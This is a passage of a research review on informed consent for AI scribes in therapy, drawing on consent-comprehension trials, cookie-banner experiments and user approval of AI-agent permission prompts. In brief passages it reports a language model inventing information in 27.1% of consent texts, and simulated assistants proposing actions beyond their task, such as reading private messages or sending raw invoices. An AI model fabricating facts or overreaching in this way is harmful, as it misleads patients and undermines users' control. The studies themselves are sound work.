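The averages are a poor guide to any one clinic because results vary widely between studies. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested what participants knew instead of asking whether they felt informed. Correct answers about randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. Correct answers about risks ranged from 7% in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali to 100% in a group of Italian patients who could look up the answers in the consent form.

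Scores also depend on how researchers ask. Tam and colleagues found that participants did better on closed questions than on open ones when asked about a study's purpose, its voluntary nature and the freedom to withdraw. People can guess from a list of answers, so open questions are probably the better test. A therapist who asks "Is that all clear?" is also asking a closed question, and a client can easily say yes without having understood.

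The figures also partly measure memory, because some researchers tested participants within an hour of their consent and others waited years. When researchers waited longer, fewer people understood confidentiality or could name a risk. A therapy client might likewise understand the scribe in January and forget the details by June. Her consent was valid when she gave it, but she can't use her right to withdraw if she has forgotten it.

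Tam and colleagues found no significant change in any component of understanding over 30 years, though they had expected new guidelines and better research methods to improve it. They suggest four possible reasons: understanding may have reached its maximum, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a change. The first looks unlikely, because some experiments have raised scores well above these averages.

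### Understanding three things at once

If a client knows she can turn off the AI scribe but thinks the recording is not sent anywhere, she understands only part of what she agreed to. The percentage of people who understand each separate fact does not show how many understand all of them.

Tam and colleagues report that 75.8% of people who had signed understood their freedom to withdraw, 66.2% understood confidentiality and 67.0% understood the risks. The share who understood all three could be anywhere from about 9% to 66%. It would be 9% if nobody missed more than one point, because the 24%, 34% and 33% who missed each point would add up to 91%. It would be 66% if everyone who missed either of the other points also missed confidentiality.

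If understanding one point made no difference to someone's chance of understanding another, the share who understood all three would be 0.758 × 0.662 × 0.670, or about 34%. The true figure is probably between 34% and 66%, since a person who reads easily or had a patient doctor is likely to grasp several points together. Tam and colleagues did find that less educated participants were less likely to understand several of the components. This estimate is rough because the three percentages come from different sets of studies. It would mean that between about 8 and 17 of the invented therapist's 25 clients understood all three points.

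Total scores can look much worse than the separate percentages. *Cluster randomized trial assessing the effects of rapid ethical assessment* found that only 4.7% of its control group in rural northern Ethiopia scored 75% or more on a 25-question test. In a rheumatology study from Argentina that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 14.3% of participants showed a high level of knowledge about their trial.

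### Feeling informed

In the same Argentinian study, 51.4% of participants rated their own knowledge as high. Most of them overestimated it, and neither they nor their doctors had an obvious way to notice.

A more recent survey found a closer match between how well people thought they understood and how well they actually understood. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 Romanian adults an online description of a minor diagnostic procedure and asked eight questions about it. The average score was high, at 6.8. People who thought they had understood tended to score better, but the correlation was only moderate (0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match). The participants were younger and better educated than most patients, and none was about to have the procedure.

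Some consent forms, such as Hoag's for its AI scribe, ask patients to certify their own understanding. Given these results, that certification is good evidence that a patient felt informed, but much weaker evidence that she understood what she was agreeing to.

### Plainer forms and longer conversations

People who want to repair consent can draw on a review by Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, which covers randomised trials of 54 ways to help people understand a consent request. Where possible, the reviewers pooled the results as standardised mean differences, which express the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. With a difference of 1, the average person in the group given the improved consent process would score higher than about 84% of the comparison group.

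| Method | Pooled effect on understanding | How many versions clearly helped |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or better-designed form | 1.73 | 9 of 22 |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 in the abstract, 1.03 in the results | 3 of 6 |
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 0.30, not statistically significant | 5 of 16 |
| Quiz with feedback | Not pooled | 1 of 3 |

The large effect for simpler forms comes mostly from simulations, in which people read about a study they were not going to join. The effect was 2.23 in simulations and 0.57 in real studies, where the confidence interval included zero.

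A later trial with real patients supports that caution. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (Grady, Touloumi and colleagues, 2017) covered 154 clinics that were recruiting people with HIV for a treatment study. Half of the clinics used a 5,927-word consent form and half used a 1,821-word one. Among 4,229 participants, 82% of those given the long form and 80.2% of those given the short one understood randomisation. Neither that difference nor the difference in total comprehension scores was statistically significant.

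In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (2026), Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues got a different result when people read alone. They showed each of 334 American adults one of three online forms for the same stroke-prevention trial, then asked 14 questions. Readers of the original 21-page form answered 65.7% correctly. Those who read a 14-page version with simpler words, shorter sentences and tables answered 79.3% correctly. Readers of a three-page version, written just as simply, scored 69.3%, which was not significantly better than the original.

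The results of the two trials are compatible. Staff at the HIV clinics talked to patients before they signed, and at nearly half of the clinics they usually spent an hour or more explaining the study, so patients had less need to rely on the form. Grady and colleagues' short form was also only about one school grade easier to read than the long one, while Emanuel and colleagues lowered the reading level of theirs by almost five grades. Emanuel and colleagues' trial is more relevant to a clinic that plans to rely on a screen and a checkbox. It suggests that plain language helps, but that a very short notice may leave out information people need.

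*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a video to written consent information made no significant difference to how many people agreed or how much they understood. The 1,535 participants were considering whether to join a study of obesity and heart disease. Everyone got an 11-page online text, and three of the four groups also got a video of about 13 minutes, presented by a doctor, a patient or an animation.

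Conversation has worked better, though few trials have tested it. Nishimura and colleagues reviewed one in which 230 cancer patients went through the usual consent process and some also had a phone call with an oncology nurse. The call raised the average score from 66% to 83%. After the researchers in Ethiopia adapted the consent process to local conditions, the share of people scoring 75% or more rose from 4.7% to 43%.

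Teach-back is promising but unproven, judging by studies of quizzes with feedback, the method most similar to it. In one trial, 100 older volunteers took a test about a study, and one group repeated it up to three times if they made mistakes. That group averaged 89%, compared with 69% for the others, although some of the gain may have come from practising the same questions. In two small comparisons, staff asked patients with mental illness scripted questions during the explanation and then gave them the answers. Scores rose from 57% to 67% or 68%, but with only 24 and 32 patients, chance could explain the difference.

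### Consent forms written or explained by AI

Language models can rewrite a dense form in seconds. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in medical consent. In most of the studies that compared forms, the AI's version was easier to read, lowering the school grade needed to understand it by 10% to 47%.

But few of these studies tested patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, found that none of the studies of AI-written surgical consent documents showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model shortened the sentences, but reviewers gave its descriptions of the risks lower marks. Making a sentence about bleeding easier to read can remove details that would have worried a patient.

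AI can also add false information. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, a 2026 study from a Beijing hospital, the DeepSeek model wrote consent information for 70 rheumatology patients. Three specialists who didn't know who had written each text scored the AI's versions higher than the physicians' (median score 60 versus 50). But 27.1% of the AI's texts contained made-up information, compared with none of the physicians'. If a clinic used a model to describe its scribe, someone would have to check every statement about storage and deletion against the vendor's contract.

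Letting patients question a chatbot may be more useful than giving them a rewritten form. Dababneh and colleagues describe a Turkish trial in which patients who could ask GPT-3 about a heart examination understood its risks better than those who only had the usual talk with a physician. In a Canadian trial on vasectomy, men who used ChatGPT before their appointment needed about three minutes less with the doctor. Their doctors also thought they understood more, but an impression is weaker evidence than a test. Both trials used models several generations old, so newer ones may explain procedures better.

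A chatbot could also run a teach-back, but it may not do so unprompted. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* (2025) looked at common cancer operations and found that the chatbots almost never checked whether the reader had understood. The only exception was a ChatGPT answer that offered help with a pathology result.

### A ticked box and 4,500 public chats

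In 2025, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users for consent through a checkbox that looked clear but came with no conversation about what it meant. Users could create a link to a chat to show it to other people. The window that displayed the link also had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" in smaller type.

Google indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, some of them highly personal, according to Fortune (2025). Morris (2025) reports in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that the chats did not directly identify users, but several contained details that could help identify them. OpenAI at first defended the feature's label as "sufficiently clear", then removed the feature. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

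In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, Willison (2025) responds to the many commentators who could not see how anyone had misread the box. To understand it, users had to know that a link can be open to anyone who has it and still be hard to find, that "web searches" meant Google and its rivals rather than a search of their own chats, and that a website can decide whether search engines list its pages. Willison adds that the option made so little sense that a user could reasonably have concluded it meant something else, since hardly anyone who wants to send a chat to a friend also wants strangers to find it.

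We can't calculate an error rate from this case, because some people may have wanted an audience and nobody has published how many users ticked the box knowing what it did. With about 700 million people using ChatGPT each week, 4,500 chats could come from a tiny minority. But the box met the usual standard for express consent, since it was unticked by default and sat beside a short description, and it still led to enough accidents that the company abandoned it.

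Better wording might not prevent every misunderstanding. Willison describes a button in Meta's AI app labelled "Post to feed", with a plain warning that anyone could see the conversation. He thought the wording was very good, yet people had been publishing embarrassing chats without realising, though Meta may have changed the wording before he saw it. It is hard to tell from the outside whether these users misunderstood the words or never read them.

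A scribe's settings pose similar problems. "Retain de-identified transcripts" is short and accurate, but a client won't understand much from it unless she knows what a transcript includes, who keeps it and how well removing names hides a person's identity.

### From a trial to a therapist's office

Clinical trial participants should, in some ways, understand what they agree to better than patients who tick a clinic's checkbox. An ethics committee reviews the trial's consent form, trained staff explain it, and participants know they are making an unusual decision. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in routine care are therefore unlikely to understand more than trial participants, and may well understand less. This inference is reasonable, but the studies they reviewed did not test it.

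An AI scribe is much easier to explain than a drug trial. Most people know what a recording is, and clients don't have to understand randomisation or placebos, two of the ideas that trial participants find hardest. The share of trial participants who understood randomisation (52.1%) is therefore not a fair estimate of how many clients will understand a scribe.

What happens to the recording afterwards is harder to understand, and biobank studies offer a closer comparison. *Research participants’ perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes an American study in which 54% of participants could not correctly say whom they had allowed to share their data with. A quarter did not remember signing a consent form. In a Swedish biobank, only 31.6% knew they could withdraw. These figures also depend on memory, but they suggest that people lose track of data-sharing permissions especially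 easily, perhaps because nothing in their daily lives reminds them.

The two 2026 trials of online forms, which participants read and answered without staff, are the closest in format to a checkbox, and their results were fairly good. Gouda and colleagues tested only people who had agreed to join, and 86.4% of them got at least five of seven questions right, though someone could get five right and still be wrong about, say, the study's procedures and the right to withdraw. Emanuel and colleagues told participants that they were studying comprehension, put a timer on every page and asked them to set aside uninterrupted time. A client who ticks a box on her phone in the waiting room has no timer and expects no test, so she will probably take in less than people in these trials.

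### High and low standards of understanding

These figures support Millum and Bromwich's point that many trial participants lack full understanding. Many would not meet even Dougherty's more modest standard, which covers only major risks, benefits and alternatives. On Tam and colleagues' figures, 36% of participants misunderstood the alternative treatment open to them, so at least that many would not meet this standard.

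A ticked box is therefore not enough to meet such a standard. Frischmann and Rajtmajer want evidence that the person understood, and some research projects already collect it. *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program* describes an iPhone study that asks four questions after the consent screens and sends anyone who answers wrongly back to the beginning. Such tests can drive volunteers away. Harvard's Personal Genome Project gave volunteers a study guide and made them pass an enrolment exam, and almost 60% dropped out, according to *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems*. A therapist can avoid most of these dropouts because she can correct a wrong answer on the spot. If the client still doesn't understand, the therapist leaves the scribe off and the session goes ahead.

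Clients need to understand much less on the view that a click is enough. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a client needs to know only that she is giving permission, how to refuse and roughly what she is permitting. The closest items in the meta-analysis are whether participants knew they were in a study and whether they knew that taking part was voluntary. About 75% understood each, so between 49% and 75% understood both. Some of the others may have understood at the time and forgotten later. Even so, it is not safe to assume that everyone who signed met this lower standard.

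Most therapy clients would probably understand enough to meet the low standard for drafting notes, particularly if the therapist says aloud that she would like to record. The biobank results give much less reason to think they would meet it for the vendor's own research. Similarly, a ChatGPT user who thought "discoverable" meant that her friends could open the link did not permit Google to list her chat, even if consent requires very little understanding. A clinic could therefore accept a simple yes for the notes but still need a proper conversation with the client before the vendor keeps anything.

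The results from the phone calls and the plainer forms are somewhat encouraging, but people who want to improve consent should test their own drafts. The short message proposed earlier for the therapist's clients might work, since a scribe is simpler than a stroke trial, or it might fail as the three-page form did. Asking twenty clients a few open questions about it would probably reveal the worst problems.

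Some people will not understand even a good explanation. In Gouda and colleagues' online study, about one in seven participants gave fewer than five correct answers. At that rate, 68 of a clinic's 500 clients would agree to the scribe without understanding it well. A legal deadline for deleting recordings would protect clients whether or not they understood.

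## Do people read what they accept, and does repeated asking make it worse?

A client can understand a consent form only if she reads it. Critics of checkboxes tend to make three claims, often together: people accept terms without reading them, the design of the request steers their answer, and repeated requests wear down their attention. These claims should be considered separately because each problem needs a different remedy. A shorter form may help people who don't read, and a visible "no" button may help people whom the design steers. If repetition itself reduces attention, the clinic has to ask less often. There is strong evidence on reading and design, but surprisingly little on repetition.

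### Agreeing without reading

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The sign-up page let them agree to the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did. Reading the policy should have taken about 30 minutes, but half of those who opened it left within 14 seconds. Everyone was then shown the terms of service, which should have taken 16 minutes to read, and half left that page within 14 seconds. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Some 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

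Older people behaved similarly. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, and 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. This time the policy let NameDrop turn on the camera or microphone of a user's device and record at any time without further notice, and 91.4% accepted it. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted them.

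The participants thought they were evaluating a website before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to read than someone about to discuss her marriage in front of a microphone. But real shoppers read no more than they did. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read a small part of it.

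Bakos and colleagues tested the economic idea of an informed minority, in which a few careful buyers can keep a seller's terms fair for everyone else. At the rate they observed, a clinic with 500 clients could expect at most one to open the vendor's terms. Therapy clients may well be more careful than software buyers, but they would have to be vastly more careful to put any pressure on a vendor.

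People's own reports are not conclusive evidence of whether they read. In a 2019 survey that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite, 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, which is hard to reconcile with the 77.6% who skipped NameDrop's. An earlier draft by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen suggests that such surveys greatly overstate how many people read because being asked directly puts them under pressure. The same doubt applies to the declarations patients sign on forms such as Hoag's.

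*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a participant who skipped the policies because it was a hassle to face pages of privacy text when "the site you are joining is there to do something much more interesting". A consent form similarly delays a therapy client who has come to talk to her therapist.

People look at a short text if it is in front of them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment from 2013 in which some participants saw a checkbox with a link to a privacy statement. Almost 80% of the 64 people in that group ticked the box without following the link. Others saw the 451-word statement itself and spent close to a minute on it. Reading it all would take nearly two minutes at 250 words a minute, a common estimate for adults, so they probably skimmed it, which is still much better than not looking at it. The message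 proposed earlier for the therapist's clients has 56 words and takes about 13 seconds to read, so the clinic should print it on the form instead of linking to it.

Across four studies, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that fine print consumers had ignored when they signed still harmed them once they discovered a fraud. Similarly, a client who learns that a receptionist misdescribed the recording might conclude from the form she ticked that she has no right to complain.

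### How the design changes the answer

Some of the best evidence on design comes from cookie banners. In *I Refuse if You Let Me*, Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 4 million answers to the banners that one company supplied to 434 websites. At first, a visitor could accept every cookie with one click but had to open a second screen to refuse any. On 25 August 2022, the company added a "Reject All" button for visitors from countries covered by the GDPR. The share of those visitors who refused at least some cookies rose from about 3.5% to about 21%. In North and Latin America, where the banner stayed the same, the share remained near 2%.

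The 4 million figure slightly overstates the evidence for this result, since 93% of the answers came from Latin America and less than 2% from GDPR countries. But GDPR countries still supplied about 72,000 answers, and the abrupt change on the day the button appeared is hard to explain in any other way. Jha and colleagues counted only visitors who answered the banner, so their percentages exclude everyone who ignored it.

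In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) ran a field experiment that also included people who closed the banner. They paid 563 Americans to install a browser extension that showed the researchers' own banners and, where it could, passed each answer to the website. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week. The extension chose one of six banner designs at random for each site.

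On a neutral banner, with "accept", "reject" and "settings" all visible, people accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% in ordinary browsing. Hiding the "reject" button behind "settings" cut the refusal rate by 17.8 percentage points from 24% on the assigned sites, and by 9.4 points from 14% in ordinary browsing. Changing the colours or the order of the buttons never raised acceptance by more than about four points. The table gives approximate shares for ordinary browsing, calculated by adding the estimated effects to the neutral rates.

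| Banner | Accept all | Refuse all | Close without answering | Choose some cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buttons visible | 61% | 14% | 22% | 3% |
| "Reject" hidden | 66% | 5% | 24% | 5% |
| "Accept" hidden | 18% | 23% | 52% | 7% |

People who close a cookie banner often misunderstand what that does. In the survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants believed closing it meant refusing cookies, 21.7% believed it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. American websites normally treat a closed banner as acceptance, so many people who thought they had refused were being tracked.

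Farronato and colleagues nevertheless calculate that acceptance is a better default than refusal for the average person, by less than ten cents a week, because most people would accept anyway. Someone who usually refuses would be about a dollar a week worse off under that default. A therapy clinic has no reason to copy it, because wrongly treating silence as a yes lets a company hear a session that the client meant to keep private, while wrongly treating it as a no means the therapist spends a quarter of an hour writing notes.

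These results partly support the view that a click is enough. Most participants accepted cookies even when refusing was just as easy, so trickery explains only part of the acceptance online. They were about seven percentage points more likely to accept on websites they normally visited, and noticeably less likely to accept on adult, political and government sites. When asked why they had accepted, 38.6% mentioned trust in the website. A fast answer can rest on a sensible rule of thumb, but this one could mislead a therapy client, who has good grounds to trust her therapist and may extend that trust to a vendor she knows nothing about.

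An earlier experiment seems to contradict these findings. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) showed 228 people in Britain eight news websites with different banners. Most agreed to every request, whether or not the design pushed them to. In a second experiment, with another 255 people, the designs preselected refusal or made acceptance take extra steps, and many more refused. The most likely explanation is that a push towards "yes" can't raise agreement much when nearly everyone already agrees. Oddly, participants in both experiments felt more in control when the design put an obstacle in their way, so a clinic shouldn't judge its form by asking whether clients feel in control.

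Some banner studies deserve less weight than those by Jha and colleagues and Farronato and colleagues, who observed people on real websites. Bielova (2022) regards tests on real websites as the most realistic. *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns*, Bielova's report for the French privacy regulator, reviewed ten banner studies. Three had between 40 and 150 participants, mostly students or the researchers' own acquaintances.

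By these standards the therapist's prompt is badly designed. It has no button for refusal, and if the client refuses, the therapist has to write the notes by hand. If hiding a button behind one extra click removes two-thirds of refusals in ordinary browsing, a quarter of an hour of extra work is a serious obstacle. She is supposed to report her client's answer, not her own, but the risk is that the extra work will lead her to take a doubtful answer as a yes, such as when a client says "I suppose so" and looks at the floor.

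### More prompts, same choices

Many people complain about consent fatigue, but few studies have tested it. Bielova writes that Europeans have developed it after years of banners, but this is background to the review, not one of its results. Farronato and colleagues tested it by randomly assigning participants to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or at most once every 60 minutes during the week of ordinary browsing. The first group saw banners on 53% of the websites they visited, and the second on 30%. The two groups accepted, refused and closed banners at nearly the same rates, with no statistically significant differences.

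This is limited evidence against the fatigue theory. The acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points higher in the group that saw more banners, with a confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher. The experiment therefore rules out a dramatic effect but not a moderate one. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between 30% and 53% may be too narrow to reveal fatigue. The study also lasted only a week, so it can't show how people would behave after many months, and its American participants ordinarily see fewer banners than Europeans do.

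Another of their results looks more like fatigue. The share of banners that people closed without answering rose by about two percentage points a day. For the same participant, closing rose by 2.3 points for every ten websites already visited, and acceptance fell by two points. These changes were not randomized, and Farronato and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people lost interest in the study. That may be right, but a therapist losing interest in her consent prompt is what people who worry about fatigue have in mind.

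Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell's field experiment on consent dialogs, published in 2010, suggests why a week-long comparison could miss the problem. According to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people accept a dialog by rule of thumb if it resembles familiar boilerplate. They would have learned that habit from years of using other software. Both of Farronato and colleagues' groups presumably arrived with it, and a few more or fewer banners would hardly change it. On this account, a therapist could tick the box without thinking on her first day with the scribe because it looks like every other one.

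Brain-imaging research on security warnings has studied habituation, the weakening of a response to something a person has seen many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites work on such warnings as evidence that repeated exposure can reduce attention. Brain imaging gives more direct evidence about attention than a count of clicks does. But less attention doesn't always mean a worse decision, since someone who recognises a prompt may need only a glance to answer it properly. The worry is greatest for prompts like the therapist's, which look the same every time even though the right answer occasionally changes.

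Salerno and colleagues studied software practitioners who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files and ask permission before some steps. Of the 107 who answered questions about these requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. Asked how they handled requests, with more than one answer allowed, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One practitioner said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using a fast tool.

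However, about three-quarters of the same people said they looked harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. They seem to save their attention for requests that look risky. A therapist may do this too, but her consent checkbox looks the same whether or not a client has doubts.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, a programming agent. That rate could reflect fatigue, but careful users would also approve about 93% of requests if that many were reasonable.

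### Why steady choices don't show steady attention

Farronato and colleagues measured what people chose, but people can keep making the same choice while paying less and less attention. In Graßl and colleagues' first experiment, for example, most participants gave the same answer all eight times. When asked how much they had thought about each decision, they gave an average rating of about 21 on a scale from 0 to 100.

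Suppose that, five times a year, one of the therapist's clients would rather not have that day's session recorded but won't bring it up herself. A therapist who asks properly before each of the year's 1,150 sessions discovers all five and ticks the box 1,145 times, a 99.6% rate of agreement. One who ticks out of habit discovers none and records 100% agreement. The prompt exists to catch those five sessions, but an experiment that could miss a change of six points would certainly miss a difference of 0.4 points.

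The example also explains why a therapist might stop asking without noticing. In the Kaiser evaluation mentioned earlier, fewer than 0.5% of patients refused the scribe. If almost everyone agrees, a therapist who assumes consent is almost always right and is rarely corrected.

To test whether people are paying attention, researchers need requests that a careful person would refuse. The first-born clause tested whether people read what they accepted. Two experiments from 2026 used a similar method to test whether people paid attention to what they approved, again with AI agents.

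### What people approve when they should refuse

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the tasks required and seven that went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and they approved the unnecessary ones 40.3% of the time. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read private messages that the tasks gave it no reason to open.

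This is a poor record, but people weren't approving actions blindly, because they allowed necessary actions more often, about 94% of the time. Some approvals of unnecessary actions may also have reflected what people wanted. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a nervous traveller might appreciate. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unnecessary actions falls to about 32%.

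Yan's other groups saw fewer prompts and approved more. People who saw ten prompts approved 46.1% of the same seven actions. A third group wrote rules beforehand telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take each kind of action. They saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. The group with 18 prompts did best, the opposite of what we would expect if every extra prompt made people less careful.

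The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the designs differed in other ways and people who had written rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask". Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison does show that cutting the number of prompts won't by itself make people more careful with the rest. Responses to 18 prompts in one sitting also reveal little about how people would respond to 1,150 in a year.

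What people approve seems to depend a good deal on what the prompt tells them. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor an unremarkably named file containing the raw invoices. Participants who saw an ordinary prompt describing only the next step approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Other participants, who saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a sentence stating what the action would do, approved 24.2%.

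Most of that improvement came from simply having the facts. People who saw the same facts in a plain chronological list approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests, and the difference between that and 24.2% could be chance. The fuller prompts also slightly reduced approvals of harmless requests, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

The therapist's checkbox, like the ordinary prompt, leaves out the relevant facts. A fuller version might read, "Maria said yes to notes in January and no to the company keeping a copy. Retention is on." A therapist would be very unlikely to tick that without a second look. Her task differs from the one in these experiments, where people judged requests against instructions on a screen. She has to vouch for what her client wants, and her best source for that is the client sitting opposite her.

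### What 1,150 confirmations cost

Farronato and colleagues' participants took an average of 7.34 seconds to answer or close a neutral banner during ordinary browsing. If the therapist spends that long on each of her 1,150 confirmations, they take about 2.3 hours a year, or three minutes a week. Yan's participants took 142 seconds over 18 prompts, just under eight seconds each, and at that rate her confirmations would take about 2.5 hours a year. Both figures come from other settings, but they give the right order of magnitude. The scribe saves the therapist at least five and a half hours every week, so the time her checkbox takes is a weak argument against it.

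The figure is more useful as a measure of what a prompt can achieve. "I confirm the client has consented" is six words, which she can read in about a second and a half. However carefully she reads it, she can't learn from the prompt whether it is true, because that depends on a conversation with the client. If she spends seven seconds on the prompt without having that conversation, she has confirmed only her own assumption. The Toronto-area physician estimates that a proper explanation takes two to five minutes.

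Farronato and colleagues estimate that a single browser setting, of the kind Klonick suggests, would be worth about $3.70 a week more to each person than the best banners they could design. Nearly all the benefit is time saved. Their participants visited 53 websites a week, so a banner on every site would take about six and a half minutes a week. Even people who prefer different choices on different sites would gain from a single setting. By their calculation, banners could match the setting only if people dealt with each one in 0.64 seconds.

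The estimate assumes that people's choices reflect what is good for them, except for mistakes about closing banners, which the researchers corrected for. It also leaves out effects on other people. Still, 62.4% of participants said they would prefer such a tool to answering each site's banner, which lends some support to Klonick's proposal to abolish cookie banners.

A therapy client has much less to gain from a single permanent setting, because she deals with one scribe instead of 53 websites and her standing consent can become outdated. The closest equivalent is a standing choice that she can change, as in dynamic consent. With the mix of standing choices described earlier, the therapist's 1,150 confirmations would fall to 230 and take about 28 minutes a year. The two hours saved hardly matter, so the change is worth making only if the remaining 230 get more attention, which none of these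 experiments tested.

Some people will also want the clinic to keep asking, though they may still decide carelessly when it does. Yan's participants could have settled most decisions in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked about.

In *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz treat attention as scarce and suggest reserving it for surprises. Sellers could enforce an unexpected and unfavourable term only if they disclosed it in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. They would have to leave out anything customers already expect, so that the box didn't fill up with trivia. A clinic could apply the same principle to its prompts. If a client had given standing consent, the therapist would see no prompt on an ordinary day. A prompt would appear,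 stating what was different, if the vendor changed its retention terms, if the client brought her husband to the session, or if she had asked to decide each time.

The clinic could also measure therapists' attention. With their knowledge, and with recording disabled, the software could occasionally show a practice prompt that is plainly wrong, such as one stating that a client has agreed when her file shows she refused. The clinic could then count how often therapists tick these prompts by mistake. If they caught nearly all of them in March and half of them in November, the clinic would have its own evidence of habituation and a reason to change the prompt.

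## What patients agree to when an AI scribe listens

How people respond to cookie banners and simulated assistants is only a rough guide to how they behave in a clinic. In a New York study, Lawrence and colleagues found that many patients who agreed to an AI scribe after a brief description did not agree after a full one. They recommend asking patients before the visit and again during it.

### A short description and a full one

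The study took place at NYU Langone, a large academic health system. The researchers emailed 34 clinicians who had joined an early pilot of the scribe, and 18 let them watch appointments, including the moment when the clinician introduced the tool and asked for spoken consent. The researchers then interviewed those 18 clinicians.

To protect privacy, the researchers recruited patients separately, through a commercial research app called Dscout. They chose 103 NYU Langone patients who reported that a clinician had used a scribe at one of their visits. Each patient received $30 for a 60-minute survey, which covered their real visits and hypothetical situations.

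Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6%) consented when given basic information about the scribe, and 57 (55.3%) consented when given details about its AI features, data storage and the company's involvement. Both percentages are out of all 103 patients, so the same people must have answered both times. The consent of at least 27 of the 84 (32%) therefore depended on what the brief description left out. The number could be as high as 46, but only if all 19 people who hadn't agreed after the brief description agreed after the full one, which is hard to believe. Even then, the drop would be too large to be due to chance.

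If the hypothetical therapist's 25 clients resembled these patients, about 20 would say yes to a brief description and about 14 to a full one. If she gave only the brief description, her consent log would show that 20 clients agreed, but not which six would have said no to the full one.

The full description added several facts at once, so the study can't show which of them put people off. Other answers in the survey suggest that the vendor's involvement mattered. Of those surveyed, 61 patients (59.2%) did not want their data shared with the scribe's vendor. Since only 19 had not agreed to the brief description, at least 42 of the 84 who accepted it objected to that sharing. Most scribes can't work without sharing data with the vendor, though some patients may have taken "shared" to mean that the vendor would use the data for its own purposes. One patient was happy for a doctor to try new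 technology "as long as it doesn't involve selling personal data to third parties".

Patients may not think about the vendor until someone mentions it. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, a survey at an academic medical centre that had not yet introduced its scribe, collected 1,330 comments about possible problems. Of these, 39% were about the accuracy of the notes, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about dislike of being recorded.

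The New York results also make a brief description hard to defend under Millum and Bromwich's disclosure rule, which covers relevant facts that patients would reasonably expect to hear. Of the 103 patients, 99 rated how the audio was used as important or very important to their decision, 99 rated where it was sent that way, and 101 rated who had access to it that way. A clinician who knows these details can't easily claim that patients wouldn't expect to hear them.

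There are good reasons not to treat 32% as a forecast. The patients were 37 years old on average, more than four in five had a college or postgraduate education, and all were willing to spend an hour on a research app. Saying no is also easier in a survey, where no doctor is waiting for the answer. A second, longer description may make people suspicious simply because someone thought the extra facts worth mentioning. Lawrence and colleagues caution that their study can't establish causes, but it shows that the facts missing from a typical request matter to many people who say yes.

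### What clinicians know, and whether they ask

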